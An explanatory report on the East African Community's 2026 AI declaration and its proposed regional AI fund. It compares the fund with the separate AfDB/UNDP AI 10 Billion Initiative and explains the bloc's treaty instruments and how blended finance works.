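# The East African Community's AI declaration and the plan for a regional AI fund

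## The East African Community and the two announcements of 2026

Ministers of the East African Community (EAC), a bloc of eight states, adopted the EAC Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali, Rwanda, on 1 April 2026. *Artificial Intelligence for a Resilient, Inclusive and Innovative East Africa* (Sibomana, Mukanyiligira and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of the conference where the ministers met, contains the full text of the declaration's fifteen resolutions. In the fourth, the ministers resolved to set up a Regional AI Technologies Fund, which would combine public and private money to pay for AI research and products in East Africa.

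Seven weeks earlier, the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had launched a different programme in Nairobi, the AI 10 Billion Initiative. Its sponsors hope to raise up to $10 billion for AI across the continent by 2035. East Africa's ministers do not have a $10 billion fund, although readers could easily get that impression from later press reports that conflated the two announcements.

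### The Community and its organs

The EAC describes itself as a regional intergovernmental organisation. Its members, called Partner States, are Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Rwanda, Somalia, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda, and its headquarters are in Arusha, Tanzania. Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania formed the first Community in 1967, but it collapsed ten years later. The same three countries signed the present treaty in November 1999. Rwanda and Burundi joined in 2007, South Sudan in 2016, the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2022 and Somalia in March 2024.

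The members have a customs union and a common market, and they intend to add a single currency and eventually a political federation. Progress is slow. In 2013 they signed a protocol that provided for a monetary union within ten years, but the Community still listed the single currency among its priorities for 2022–2026.

The Community's Secretary General, Stephen Mbundi, gave the newest official figures in a speech in August 2026. He put the population at more than 331 million and the combined gross domestic product at about $357 billion, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *East African Community (EAC) Secretary General calls for stronger public-private partnership*. That is roughly $1,080 a person. The population figure is probably older than the speech, since the EAC's fact page gives 331.1 million for 2023. The Partner States still trade mostly with countries outside the Community. Only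 $19.7 billion of their $156.7 billion in total trade in 2025, about an eighth, was between members. Mbundi blamed non-tariff barriers, inconsistent regulation, poor infrastructure and a shortage of finance for small firms.

The Summit, the meeting of heads of state or government, is the Community's highest body and sets its strategic direction. Below it is the Council of Ministers, which the EAC calls its central decision-making and governing organ. The Council is made up of the ministers who handle regional cooperation in each country, and it meets twice a year, once immediately before a Summit. Article 9 of the *East African Community Treaty* (1999) also establishes a Co-ordination Committee, Sectoral Committees, a court, a legislative assembly and a Secretariat.

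Sectoral Councils do not appear in that list. A Sectoral Council is a meeting of the ministers for one field, acting within the treaty. For example, when the finance ministers met as a Sectoral Council in Arusha in 2026, they adopted a common budget theme and agreed that every Partner State would read its national budget on 11 June, according to Uganda's Ministry of Finance. The similarly named Sectoral Committees prepare programmes and priorities for each field, monitor progress and report to the Co-ordination Committee, according to the EAC.

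The Secretariat is the executive arm. According to the EAC's *The Secretariat*, it ensures that the Council's regulations and directives take effect, under a Secretary General whom the Summit appoints for a single five-year term. The East African Legislative Assembly passes the Community's laws. The Council approved a budget proposal of $110.9 million for 2026/27, and its chair, Rebecca Kadaga of Uganda, then took it to the assembly, according to Zawya's *EAC tables $110.9mln budget as new Tanzanian lawmakers join EALA*.

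The EAC's leadership was changing as the AI conference approached. According to HapaKenya's *Key Takeaways from the 25th Ordinary EAC Heads of State Summit* (2026), Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, took over as chair at the Summit of 7 March 2026, and the leaders appointed Mbundi to succeed Veronica Nduva as Secretary General. SONNA, Somalia's state news agency, gave 25 April as the start of Mbundi's term, so the ministers adopted the AI declaration in Nduva's last weeks in office.

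### The four institutions behind the announcements

Two of the Community's nine specialised institutions ran the Kigali conference. The East African Science and Technology Commission (EASTECO), based in Kigali, has a mandate to promote and coordinate "the development, management and application" of science, technology and innovation in the region, according to EASTECO's *Conferences*. The Inter-University Council for East Africa (IUCEA), based in Kampala, does similar work for higher education. Its acting head, Idris Rai, told the conference that the region's universities were not ready for AI and lacked skilled staff, suitable curricula and equipment.

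IUCEA and EASTECO have also created an EAC AI Alliance, with support from GIZ, the German government's development agency. The alliance is meant to bring governments, universities and companies into one framework. According to iAfrica, IUCEA's reasoning is that the eight countries have been working separately and their efforts have stayed small. The two institutions, neither of which is a financial institution, are also working on a regional AI strategy.

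The African Development Bank is one. As a development bank, it belongs to its member governments and finances projects for economic and social development. According to the Bank's description of itself, published by GFANZ, a coalition of financial firms, the Bank Group comprises the Bank, the African Development Fund and the Nigeria Trust Fund, and serves 54 African member states. All eight Partner States are among them.

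UNDP is the United Nations' development agency, which advises governments and runs programmes with them. It works on AI largely through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which it opened in Rome in June 2025 with the endorsement of the G7 group of rich democracies (UNDP, 2025). The African Development Bank was already one of the Hub's collaborators. Neither the Bank nor UNDP is part of the East African Community or answers to its ministers.

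### Nairobi, February 2026

The governments of Kenya and Italy and UNDP hosted the Nairobi AI Forum on 9 and 10 February 2026. Italy treated it as part of the Mattei Plan, its programme of cooperation with Africa. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026* (2026) puts attendance at 650, including government officials, executives, financiers and company founders.

The AI 10 Billion Initiative was one of several announcements there, and some of the others were further along. The organisers also allocated 1.5 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour) to 130 African innovators, through Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the Italian computing consortium Cineca. An Italian company, Harmonic Innovation Group, presented a programme for African start-ups and a venture fund with an initial €50 million.

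The partners in the Initiative announced that they were starting to design a programme. The embassy and UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) both called this a "co-design launch". UNDP said that it and the AI Hub had "initiated co-design" with the Bank and private partners, and that they anticipated phased commitments of up to $10 billion.

The Bank's own press release, which survives as eTrade for all's copy, *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative*, makes the programme sound more settled by describing it as a "co-designed partnership". But the Bank added that it would spend the next ten months on a roadshow to find partners among governments, companies and development agencies, which fits UNDP's description of an early stage better than the word "launched" does. The Bank says the programme might unlock up to 40 million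 jobs by 2035, while UNDP and the embassy say up to 45 million.

Wide coverage began only on 23 February, almost two weeks after the Forum closed. *AfDB and UNDP Launch $10 Billion Initiative to Drive AI Adoption* (Onyeagoro, 2026), published on 24 February, followed the Bank's wording closely and dated the Forum correctly. Other reports were less careful with the date. Africa News Agency's *African Development Bank : $10B AI Initiative set to unlock 40M jobs*, for example, implies that the Forum took place on 23 February.

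### Kigali, 30 March to 1 April 2026

In January the two organisers had already scheduled the Kigali conference for 4–6 March, according to the EAC's *EASTECO and IUCEA to Host 4th Regional Science, Technology and Innovation Conference* (2026). They later moved it to the end of the month. It was the fourth in a series, after Kampala in 2019, Bujumbura in 2021 and Nairobi in 2024, and the first to deal entirely with AI.

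Sibomana and colleagues count 475 registered delegates from 18 countries. Of these, 159 were Rwandan, 273 came from abroad, and 43 gave no country. Another 977 people registered to follow online. All eight Partner States had delegates in Kigali, but Rwanda, Kenya and Uganda accounted for more than three-quarters of the online audience. Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Community's most populous member, each accounted for less than 2%.

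The organisers opened the conference on 30 March by formally launching the AI Alliance and its first project, a regional network on AI in education and research. EAC Germany's *The East African Community Takes a Defining Step* (2026) presented the launch as the main news of the day. Over the three days, plenary sessions covered infrastructure, skills, ethics, open science and East African languages. Researchers gave papers on farming, health, education, climate and industry.

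On the first morning, Shaukat Abdulrazak, the senior official for science in Kenya's government, proposed an AI innovation fund and urged governments to raise spending on research and development to at least 1% of GDP. The Science for Africa Foundation, a charity that had supported more than 20 AI innovators across the continent, reported that fragmented funding, weak infrastructure and poor access to data were holding them back. These complaints help explain why the ministers' resolutions two days later included a fund.

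The organisers also gave out prizes in a student AI contest that had drawn 3,852 participants from 110 universities and 5,126 entries. (The proceedings repeat exactly these numbers for a separate competition for young and female entrepreneurs, which looks like a copying error.)

The last day ended with the ministerial session. Monica Musenero, Uganda's science minister, gave the keynote by video from the United States and warned that East Africa would remain a consumer of other people's AI unless it produced and owned some of its own. The other listed speakers were ministers from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and South Sudan. No one from Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Somalia is on the speakers' list. Those three governments may still have been represented, since the proceedings describe the session as one for "ministers and/or their representatives" from the Partner States. But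 the declaration opens with "We, the Ministers" and no names, so it is unclear who spoke for these three of the eight members when the session endorsed the text.

Closing the conference, Usta Kaitesi, Rwanda's minister of state for foreign affairs, praised the declaration and cautioned that it had to become more than a symbol.

### How two announcements became one story

Reports from the opening in Kigali did not mention the Bank's programme. ITWeb Africa's *EAC moves to create unified "AI Sovereignty" bloc* covered common rules and control over data. Press reports linked the declaration to the programme after the ministers had acted. iAfrica wrote that the declaration "comes alongside" the $10 billion initiative and its 40 million jobs. It also cited a planned AI data centre in Uganda, and took all of these as evidence of a shift towards coordinated, large-scale investment.

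This is fair enough as a survey of recent AI news in the region, and iAfrica did not state that the $10 billion belonged to the Community. But the declaration contains no sum, so readers can mistake the $10 billion mentioned beside it for the Community's own figure. The two projects have little in common except that both concern AI.

| | Regional AI Technologies Fund | AI 10 Billion Initiative |
|---|---|---|
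| Date and place | 1 April 2026, Kigali | 9–10 February 2026, Nairobi |
| Owners | The Community's Partner States | African Development Bank, UNDP and private partners |
| Territory | Eight East African countries | The whole of Africa |
| Sum | None stated | Up to $10 billion by 2035, a target |
| Stage when announced | A resolution to establish a fund | The start of joint design |

The founding documents also contain no formal link between the two. In the declaration, the ministers thanked several partners by name, including Germany, the African Union Commission and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, but not the Bank or UNDP. None of the fifteen resolutions mentions the Initiative, although it had launched seven weeks before the ministers met. The releases from UNDP and the Bank do not mention the East African Community. A link could still come later. The Bank aimed its roadshow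 at governments, the Partner States are all members of the Bank, and the ministers promised in their final resolution to seek global and regional partnerships. An East African fund might well seek money from the Initiative, but it would do so as an applicant.

Both announcements are linked to the Continental AI Strategy, which the African Union adopted in 2024. The strategy promotes inclusive use of AI for development and calls on member states and regional blocs such as the Community to build research capacity and infrastructure and to bring AI into public services. UNDP cites it as a guide for the AI Hub's work, and the Kigali organisers cite it as background to their conference.

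The 2026 declaration is also separate from the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which came out of a continental AI summit at the Kigali Convention Centre in April 2025, almost exactly a year before the ministers met. The earlier text had 54 signatories, including the African Union, and came with plans for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, according to PC Tech Magazine's *Africa Declaration of Artificial Intelligence Launched to Drive Continental Governance and Innovation*. The two are easier to confuse because EASTECO's head, Sylvance Okoth, refers to the 2026 text in the proceedings as the "Kigali Declaration", a name that would suit either.

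## What the ministers agreed in Kigali and how far it binds them

The EAC Declaration on Artificial Intelligence takes up two pages of the conference proceedings. It opens by identifying its makers as the ministers responsible for science, technology and innovation, for information and communications technology (ICT), for education, and for East African Community affairs. In a short preamble, they recall the Community's Vision 2050, its Digital Transformation Strategy and its AI strategy as "guiding frameworks". Fifteen numbered resolutions follow the words "Hereby resolve to", matching the count in *East Africa agrees on 15 resolutions to advance AI* (Daniel, 2026), a report for South Sudan's Eye Radio.

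The declaration is a statement of political intent and does not by itself oblige any of the eight governments to act. Parts of it gained firmer backing seven months later, when a Sectoral Council adopted the regional AI strategy and approved a university course and a university network. The regional fund does not appear in the published account of that meeting.

### The fifteen resolutions

Each resolution begins with a verb, and some of these verbs express a much stronger commitment than others. The table keeps the opening verbs as Sibomana and colleagues print them and shortens the rest of each resolution.

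| No. | Verb | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support | National AI policies and strategies that fit the regional AI strategy |
| 2 | Support | The EAC AI Alliance |
| 3 | Establish and strengthen | A Regional Centre of Excellence for Emerging Technologies |
| 4 | Establish | A Regional AI Technologies Fund |
| 5 | Strengthen | AI skills, through common curricula, certification and accreditation |
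| 6 | Develop | Shared computing capacity, data centres, cloud systems and networks |
| 7 | Establish | Common frameworks for governing data |
| 8 | Establish | A Regional Multi-Stakeholder Digital Leaders Forum |
| 9 | Promote | African AI sovereignty and local digital industries |
| 10 | Elevate | AI as a priority of industrial policy |
| 11 | Promote | Responsible, ethical and inclusive AI governance |
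| 12 | Strengthen; support | Keeping skilled people; locally developed products |
| 13 | Reform | AI research and open science |
| 14 | Strengthen | Collaboration between universities and industry |
| 15 | Establish | Global and regional partnerships |

"Establish" is the most demanding verb in the resolutions, because people can check later whether the thing exists. Of the five resolutions that begin with it, three concern a centre, a fund and a forum. The other two concern data frameworks and partnerships, which are harder to check because almost any agreement could count as a partnership. Seven more resolutions begin with "support", "strengthen" or "promote", and a government could claim to have done any of these after holding a few workshops.

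All fifteen tasks are formally the ministers' own, because they did not "endorse" anything in the list or "call for" anyone else to act. But they set no deadlines or funding amounts, and they did not say which institution would carry out each task.

The ministers had heard more definite proposals during the conference. Instead of Abdulrazak's target of 1% of GDP for research, they agreed to "sustainable research financing" in resolution 13. In the keynote to the ministerial session, Monica Musenero of Uganda proposed a regional governing body such as an EAC AI Council, a framework for exchanging data across borders, and a "Made-in-EAC" brand for selling the region's AI abroad. Resolution 7 comes fairly close to the data proposal, but the declaration includes neither the AI Council nor the brand. The Digital Leaders Forum in resolution 8 may derive from the AI Council proposal, though a forum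 for harmonising national efforts is a much looser arrangement than a governing body.

Other resolutions grew out of particular sessions. The clearest example is the one on open research, the practice of making data, methods and results freely available for others to use. At a side event on the second day, the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, and the Science for Africa Foundation presented a draft vision for Africa to have its own open research system by 2034. Mahlet Teshome Kebede of the African Union Commission cautioned that such a system might be open but of little use for development unless its designers started from African conditions.

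In resolution 13 the ministers then undertook to "reform" research and to promote open science, work across disciplines, indigenous knowledge and better ways of evaluating research. The Science for Africa Foundation's *Open Research proposals adopted in East Africa's AI declaration* (2026) appeared the next day and presented this as a major boost. The ministers included the themes of the side event in the declaration but not its date, and they did not mention the vision itself, which was still a draft.

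Resolution 12 has a similar history. A panel on young innovators recommended that governments pay for results when they buy technology, so that start-ups could compete for public contracts. The ministers undertook to "revise procurement systems", without saying how. Each government buys under its own rules, so this would probably take eight separate reforms. Resolution 14, on links between universities and companies, is just as unspecific. It aims to bring university teaching closer to what employers need. Governments could largely meet resolution 10 just by writing AI into their national development plans.

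The resolutions on shared infrastructure, data, sovereignty and regulation (6, 7, 9 and 11) would take far more money or new legislation than the others, but the ministers described them in no more detail.

In the first resolution, the ministers promised to support national policies "aligned with the EAC regional Artificial Intelligence strategy", which they also recalled in the preamble as a guide. But they had not yet adopted that strategy, and officials at the same conference were still revising the draft.

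### The Alliance, the university network and the centre of excellence

The ministers resolved to support the AI Alliance, which the organisers had launched two days earlier. The Alliance follows on from dSkills@EA, a three-year digital skills project that IUCEA ran with GIZ. According to EAC Germany's *East African Community Takes a Defining Step Toward a Regional AI Network* (2026), that project trained more than 4,000 young people and worked with over 300 companies and 100 universities. Unlike the regional fund, the Alliance therefore began with working relationships and a donor.

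Its first undertaking is the Regional AI Network. IUCEA invited universities in all eight countries to apply to become "nodes". A node is a university that acts as the network's anchor in its own country and connects other institutions there with those across the border. The network has three areas of work:

- research on problems that several Partner States share
- practical AI teaching that prepares students for jobs
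- common policies on adopting AI, with attention to how it affects women and men differently

This design lets the Community start without first building a new institute. But the network depends on what its members can already do, and becoming a node does not fix the shortages that Idris Rai described to the conference.

The organisers hope that the network will eventually lead to an East African Centre of Excellence in AI, according to EAC Germany. The centre in resolution 3 has a different name and a wider subject, "Emerging Technologies". It would coordinate AI policy, research, innovation, infrastructure and skills across the Community. These are probably the same plan, but neither text connects them. The phrase "establish and strengthen" also leaves it unclear whether the centre would be new or already exists. The declaration gives the centre no host country, budget or staff.

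In resolution 8, the ministers agreed to establish the Digital Leaders Forum. It had already held its first session the day before, as a side event on the second day of the conference, so in practice the ministers were promising to continue it. Senior officials responsible for digital policy used that session to revise the draft AI strategy, discuss a structure for governing digital transformation in the region, and align their policy and investment plans more closely.

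If the ministers carry out everything on their list, at least four bodies will coordinate AI in East Africa: the Alliance, the centre, the Forum and EASTECO. The ministers did not say how the four would divide the work. Musenero's first complaint in the keynote was about fragmented national policies, and several overlapping coordinators could easily reproduce that problem at the regional level.

### How a declaration differs from a binding decision

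Under Article 14 of the Community's treaty, the Council of Ministers can make regulations, issue directives, take decisions, make recommendations and give opinions. Under Article 16, its regulations, directives and decisions bind the Partner States, the Community's institutions and most of its organs, but its recommendations and opinions do not. If a government ignores a binding measure, another Partner State or the Secretary General can eventually take the matter to the East African Court of Justice.

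Declarations are not among these instruments. Ministers can issue one whenever they meet, and it carries whatever political weight they and their governments choose to give it.

Article 14 also lets the Council set up Sectoral Councils and assign subjects to them. Their decisions on those subjects count as decisions of the Council itself, so eight science ministers can bind their governments when they meet as a Sectoral Council.

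According to the declaration, the ministers met in Kigali "on the occasion of" a conference. They did not describe themselves as a Sectoral Council or invoke any article of the treaty. Many of them could have made a binding decision on the same fifteen points, but they would have had to convene under the treaty's procedure.

Two other instruments go further than a Council decision. One is a protocol, an agreement under the treaty on one area of cooperation, such as the common market. The Summit of heads of state approves it, and the Partner States must then sign and ratify it. The process is slow and does not guarantee results, as the overdue monetary union shows.

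An act of the Community is regional legislation, which the East African Legislative Assembly has to pass as a bill and the heads of state have to assent to. Ministerial approval alone does not make a bill law. For example, the Council adopted a bill on trade barriers on 30 November 2026 for submission to the assembly. InAfrika's *EAC ministers back trade-barrier bill for regional assembly* (2026) pointed out that this approval did not abolish any charges at the border. The assembly still had to debate and enact the bill, and the Community had given no date for that.

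By this measure, the AI declaration was at a very early stage. Common data rules that companies had to obey would need an act, a protocol or matching laws in all eight member states. A fund that collected contributions from governments would presumably need at least a Council decision.

The conference organisers seem to have understood that the declaration was not final. Sibomana and colleagues, who recorded it, write that political, cultural and economic differences between the countries were a strong argument for taking "some resolutions" to "higher organs of the Partner States". They do not identify the resolutions. It is also unclear which organs they mean, because the Council and the Summit belong to the Community, while the higher organs of a state would be its cabinet or parliament.

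The ministers only resolved to establish a fund, but some press coverage made the agreement sound more final. In *The EAC Multi-Million AI Fund*, Nkurunziza (2026) reported that the member states "have launched" a fund and later referred to it as established. The declaration also contains no figure to support "multi-million" in the headline. In *East African Community Unveils Regional Framework to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence Development*, Benamara (2026) was more accurate and called the agreement a declaration in the article itself, although "framework" in the headline suggests a set of working rules.

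### Who reports back, and what became of the last resolutions

South Sudan's information minister, Ateny Wek Ateny, gave the bluntest warning at the conference. "The real measure of progress lies not in declarations, but in delivery," Ateny said, in Nkurunziza's report. Ateny also told the conference which ministries would follow up in South Sudan. According to Daniel, the information ministry would work with the ministries of higher education and of East African Community affairs. This was more specific than anything in the declaration. (The proceedings list Ateny as a speaker but record South Sudan's contribution to the panel under the foreign minister, Akuei Bona Malwal, who also promised to carry out the conference's outcomes.)

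Follow-up is weaker for the Community as a whole. The conference left individual institutions, "principally the joint partners behind the conference", to carry out the resolutions and report at the next conference, which EASTECO's head, Sylvance Okoth, expects to take place in Tanzania in March 2028. The first scheduled account of the declaration will therefore come almost two years after its adoption, mainly from EASTECO and IUCEA. Those two bodies can report on their own programmes, but they have no obvious means of making a finance ministry pay into a fund or a parliament pass a data law.

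The previous conference, in Nairobi in 2024, produced thirty ministerial resolutions, and the ministers in Kigali heard an update on them. Sibomana and colleagues report that progress varied between countries, but do not say how many of the resolutions had been completed. They list five areas in which EASTECO and IUCEA had made notable progress: capacity building, training in digital entrepreneurship, education programmes with private companies, the first steps towards science scholarships, and a student exchange scheme.

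All five are education or training programmes, and none required a new law or a large investment from governments. The evidence is weak because it comes from the organisers' own summary, but it suggests that the resolutions in the 2026 declaration most likely to progress are those that EASTECO and IUCEA can carry out themselves with help from a partner such as GIZ.

The Community has also been slow with strategies. On the day the ministers adopted the AI declaration, the organisers launched a regional space strategy for 2023–2028, with half its term already over.

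### What the Sectoral Council decided in October

GIZ, UNESCO and IUCEA ran a workshop on AI before the Community's August education conference in Nairobi as the Alliance's contribution, according to EAC Germany's *From AI Ambition to Implementation* (2026).

The more important meeting was the 21st Sectoral Council on Education, Science and Technology, Culture and Sports, held at IUCEA's new headquarters in Kampala from 27 to 31 October. The Observer's *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026) gives the fullest account. The ministers adopted the EAC Artificial Intelligence Strategy, along with strategies for digital transformation and biotechnology. They also took several decisions that put parts of the Kigali declaration into practice.

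The best known of these concerns a foundation module, an introductory course in AI for undergraduates in every subject. The module is the first concrete product of the promise in resolution 5 to harmonise curricula. The ministers approved it and assigned IUCEA to work out how to introduce it across the region, but they directed the Partner States only to "consider" adding it to degree programmes. Even if that direction is binding under Article 16, a government could discuss the module, decide against it and still have complied.

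The ministers went further on the university network, approving its "establishment and operationalisation". The organisers had launched it in March, before any body with treaty powers had agreed to it, so the Sectoral Council formally authorised a project already under way. The approval also carries out part of resolution 2, in which the ministers had promised to support the Alliance's work "through a regional network".

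The ministers also endorsed three documents on teacher education, one on curricula and the skills teachers need, one on the policies of teaching institutions, and one on codes of conduct. The Sectoral Council ordered work on AI certification benchmarks for Kiswahili, the region's main shared language. It also approved a vocational qualifications framework that should make certificates from different countries easier to compare. The framework is not specific to AI, but the declaration's promises on certification and accreditation would be difficult to keep without something like it.

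| Promise in the declaration | Action by the Sectoral Council in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| National policies that fit the regional AI strategy (1) | Adopted the strategy |
| Support for the Alliance through a regional network (2) | Approved the university network |
| Harmonised curricula (5) | Approved the AI module, which governments are to consider |
| Centre of excellence (3) | None reported |
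| Regional fund (4) | None reported |
| Digital Leaders Forum (8) | None reported |

The lower half of the table has gaps partly because the ministers who met were responsible for education and science and had little reason to settle how a fund would be financed. Other ministers may yet do so. Still, the pattern resembles that of the 2024 resolutions, in which education also moved first.

The same meeting also produced evidence that universities do not always follow binding measures. An earlier Council directive requires them to charge students from other Partner States on the same terms as national students, in local currency. According to The Observer, the ministers found that some universities had not fully complied. They recommended a regional assessment of public and private universities, with findings due at the 23rd Sectoral Council. The AI module involves more work for the same universities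 than the fee directive does, and its wording is weaker.

### Whether the AI strategy is still a draft

The strategy covers 2026–2031. At the end of March 2026 the Digital Leaders Forum was revising a draft. On 5 May the Community was still "finalising" the strategy under EASTECO's leadership, according to EAC Germany's *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026). Representatives of the Partner States went through the text at a validation workshop later that month. The workshop was meant to build consensus on the strategy and on a framework for carrying it out, according to a concept note quoted by the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. Okoth argued there that the Partner States needed a "synchronised approach" to AI.

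ITWeb's *East Africa validates regional AI strategy* then reported that the Community had validated the strategy. Validation comes before adoption and means the experts and officials consulted accept a document as ready to go to ministers. Fortunate Muyambi, EASTECO's deputy head, described validation as a shift from technical drafting to "collective regional ownership", but ITWeb still referred to the strategy as proposed. The ministers adopted it at the end of October.

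One later report seems to contradict this. On 17 November, more than two weeks after the Sectoral Council had finished meeting, Whitehead (2026) wrote in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* of a "draft EAC Artificial Intelligence Strategy before ministers". The Observer's account is the better evidence because it identifies the meeting, gives its dates and place, and lists the strategy among the texts adopted there. Whitehead's description fits the situation just before the Kampala meeting and was probably out of date when it appeared.

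Both reports could be accurate if the strategy still had to go to other ministers. The Sectoral Council in Kampala covered education, science, culture and sport. ICT ministers, who helped to make the Kigali declaration, may have wanted their own say because their field is not in that Council's title. The strategy could also have been due to go to the full Council of Ministers, which was about to meet. Neither step would make the strategy a draft again, because under Article 14 a Sectoral Council's decision counts as the Council's own if the Council had assigned it the subject, and science and technology plainly fall within this one's title.

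A Council decision to adopt a strategy binds governments to whatever the strategy contains. If it contains only aims and recommendations, governments remain nearly as free as they were under the declaration.

### The Council of Ministers in November

The 48th Ordinary Meeting of the Council of Ministers opened in Kampala in late November with a session of senior officials. The ministers took their decisions on 30 November, according to *EAC ministers move to strengthen law against cross-border trade barriers* (Akankwatsa, 2026). Besides the trade-barriers bill, they approved a framework for coordinating the social-security benefits of people who move between Partner States for work.

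InAfrika reported no decision on AI or on the regional fund. However, it links to an account by Uganda's ministry for Community affairs, and the title of that account refers to a broad policy package on trade, mobility and digital matters. The Council may therefore have dealt with one of the technology strategies. If the package included the AI strategy, the Council was confirming a decision that the Sectoral Council had taken a month earlier.

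The Council's agenda also included a review of how governments had carried out its earlier decisions, according to allAfrica's *Somalia Participates in 48th Ordinary Meeting of EAC Council of Ministers* (2026). Because the AI strategy, the module and the university network are now Council decisions, they can come up in these reviews. The centre of excellence and the regional fund rest on the declaration and will not be reviewed this way unless the Council or a Sectoral Council takes them up.

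## The regional fund and how blended finance works

The ministers described the regional fund in one sentence, the fourth resolution of the declaration. They resolved to establish it to scale up AI research, innovation and commercialisation through "flagship EAC regional programs", using blended finance and private money. In the same sentence they promised to develop "bankable regional AI projects". A project is bankable if a lender or investor can be persuaded that they will get their money back.

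Financing all of this in the same way would be hard for a single fund. Research seldom earns money for its funders, so it normally depends on grants, while a bankable project has to earn a return. Press reports have stressed one purpose or the other. Daniel called it an AI research fund, and Nkurunziza described it as a way to turn ideas into cross-border commercial ventures. The resolution supports both readings. Monica Musenero, Uganda's science minister, also told the conference that the fund would curb any rise in the cost of access to AI tools, but the ministers did not mention prices in the resolution.

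*EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund* (Agaba, 2026) correctly reported that the Partner States had only "agreed to establish" a fund, whereas Nkurunziza described a "multi-million" fund as already launched.

### The missing terms

As of 5 December 2026, eight months after the declaration, the Community appears not to have announced any of the following terms.

| Missing term | What depends on it |
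|---|---|
| Size | Whether the fund can pay for data centres or only for small companies |
| Contributors | Whether the eight governments pay, and in what shares, or leave it to outside donors |
| Manager | Who picks the investments, and at what fee |
| Legal seat | Which country's courts and tax rules apply |
| Start date | When anyone can apply |
| Rules for choosing projects | Whether the money follows the best proposals or each country gets a share |

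Some of the answers may be in the regional AI strategy. At the Digital Leaders Forum in March, participants asked for clearer financing mechanisms in the draft. The organisers of the validation workshop in May hoped it would produce commitments on "financing modalities" and a roadmap with "indicative resource requirements", according to Okitela, in *EAC regional validation meeting discusses AI strategy implementation*. The ministers adopted the strategy in October, but The Observer reported nothing about how they would pay for it.

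It is also unclear how the fund relates to another proposal from the same conference. Amine Idriss of the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, urged the Community to set up a Digital Infrastructure Trust Fund, and the session recommended that it support infrastructure, research and innovation, according to Sibomana and colleagues. The ministers left the trust fund out of the declaration. They may have meant the regional fund to take its place, or they may have meant to pay for data centres separately under resolution 6. The regional fund would have to be much larger if it paid for data centres, because a large one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a young software company may need only a few hundred thousand. Resolution 12 adds to the uncertainty by promising "innovation financing mechanisms" for locally developed products without mentioning the fund.

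### What makes finance "blended"

Blended finance uses public or charitable money to draw private investors into projects they would otherwise avoid. The public or charitable funder accepts a lower return, a longer wait or a greater risk than a commercial investor would. It might offer a cheap loan, guarantee to repay a lender if the borrower defaults, or give a grant for the studies and legal work a project needs before anyone will invest in it.

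A grant scheme is simpler. Recipients don't repay the money, so the scheme can support research that will never make a profit. But it needs new money every year, and it involves private investors only if they join later.

A borrower must repay a development bank loan with interest. The borrower is often a government, which owes the money even if the project fails. If the bank lends on ordinary terms and no private investor takes part, the loan is not blended finance, even though the money is public.

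A venture fund buys shares in young companies. Its managers expect many of these companies to fail and hope that a few will grow enough to make up for the rest. The investors normally share gains and losses in proportion to what they put in. A blended fund may buy the same shares, but its public investors have agreed to do worse than the private ones if the fund performs badly.

That agreement usually takes the form of first-loss capital, the part of a fund that absorbs losses before any other investor loses money.

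### A worked example

The figures in this hypothetical example are not estimates of what the Community plans. Suppose governments and donors put $20 million of first-loss capital into a $100 million fund, a development bank puts in $30 million, and private investors put in $50 million. They agree that losses will come out of the first-loss capital until it runs out, then out of the development bank's money, and then out of the private investors' money.

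The first-loss investors bear the first $20 million of any loss. The development bank bears the next $30 million, and the private investors bear only the part above $50 million.

| Total loss | First-loss capital ($20m) | Development bank ($30m) | Private investors ($50m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15m | $15m | $0 | $0 |
| $40m | $20m | $20m | $0 |
| $60m | $20m | $30m | $10m |

Without the agreement, the private investors would bear half of every loss because they put in half the money. They would lose $7.5 million, $20 million and $30 million in the three cases. With the agreement, the fund can lose half its value before they lose anything.

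Much of the private investors' protection here comes from the development bank taking losses before they do, and the bank might refuse to do so. If it insisted on ranking equally with them, they would share any losses beyond the first $20 million. The private investors would then lose $12.5 million instead of nothing if the fund lost $40 million, and $25 million instead of $10 million if it lost $60 million. The amount of first-loss capital is therefore little guide to how safe the private investors are unless the ranking of everyone else is also known.

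The same fund also shows why claims about how much private money a scheme attracts are hard to compare, since three different ratios are all arithmetically correct. The fund has one private dollar for every public dollar ($50 million to $50 million), but two and a half private dollars for each dollar of first-loss capital. If its promoters also counted the development bank's money as money attracted, they could advertise four dollars for each dollar of first-loss capital.

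First-loss capital protects investors from losing their money, but it does not produce a profit. If the projects in this fund only broke even, the private investors would get their $50 million back after perhaps ten years, without the interest they could have earned on government bonds. A manager who charged 2% of the fund a year, a common fee for venture funds, would also take $20 million over ten years, as much as the whole first-loss layer.

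### Whether AI projects stall for lack of money

Speakers in Kigali made the case for a fund in pieces over three days. Put together, the argument goes like this:

- AI projects in East Africa stall between pilot and market because they cannot find money.
- Private investors will not supply the money because the risk is too high.
- Public money that takes the first losses will bring them in.
- A regional fund will find more good projects than eight national funds would.

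Much testimony supports the first part of this argument. Participants in one panel agreed that many African AI initiatives fall into a "pilot trap", in which nobody designs the project to grow beyond its trial. Steve Kisakye, a co-founder of the firm Axum, told the panel that young AI companies could not get enough patient capital, meaning money from investors willing to wait years for a return. Damien Hanyurwimfura of the University of Rwanda also named limited funding as a barrier to turning research into products.

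But the same speakers also blamed problems other than finance. Kisakye said that promising products failed to grow because companies had weak access to markets and were not ready to operate at scale, and that public procurement rules kept start-ups out of government contracts. Hanyurwimfura pointed to weak links between universities and industry. The panel listed finance and gaps in policy and infrastructure as the main barriers. Nakul Jain, who runs the non-profit Wadhwani AI Global, argued that readiness for AI depended mainly on capable public institutions.

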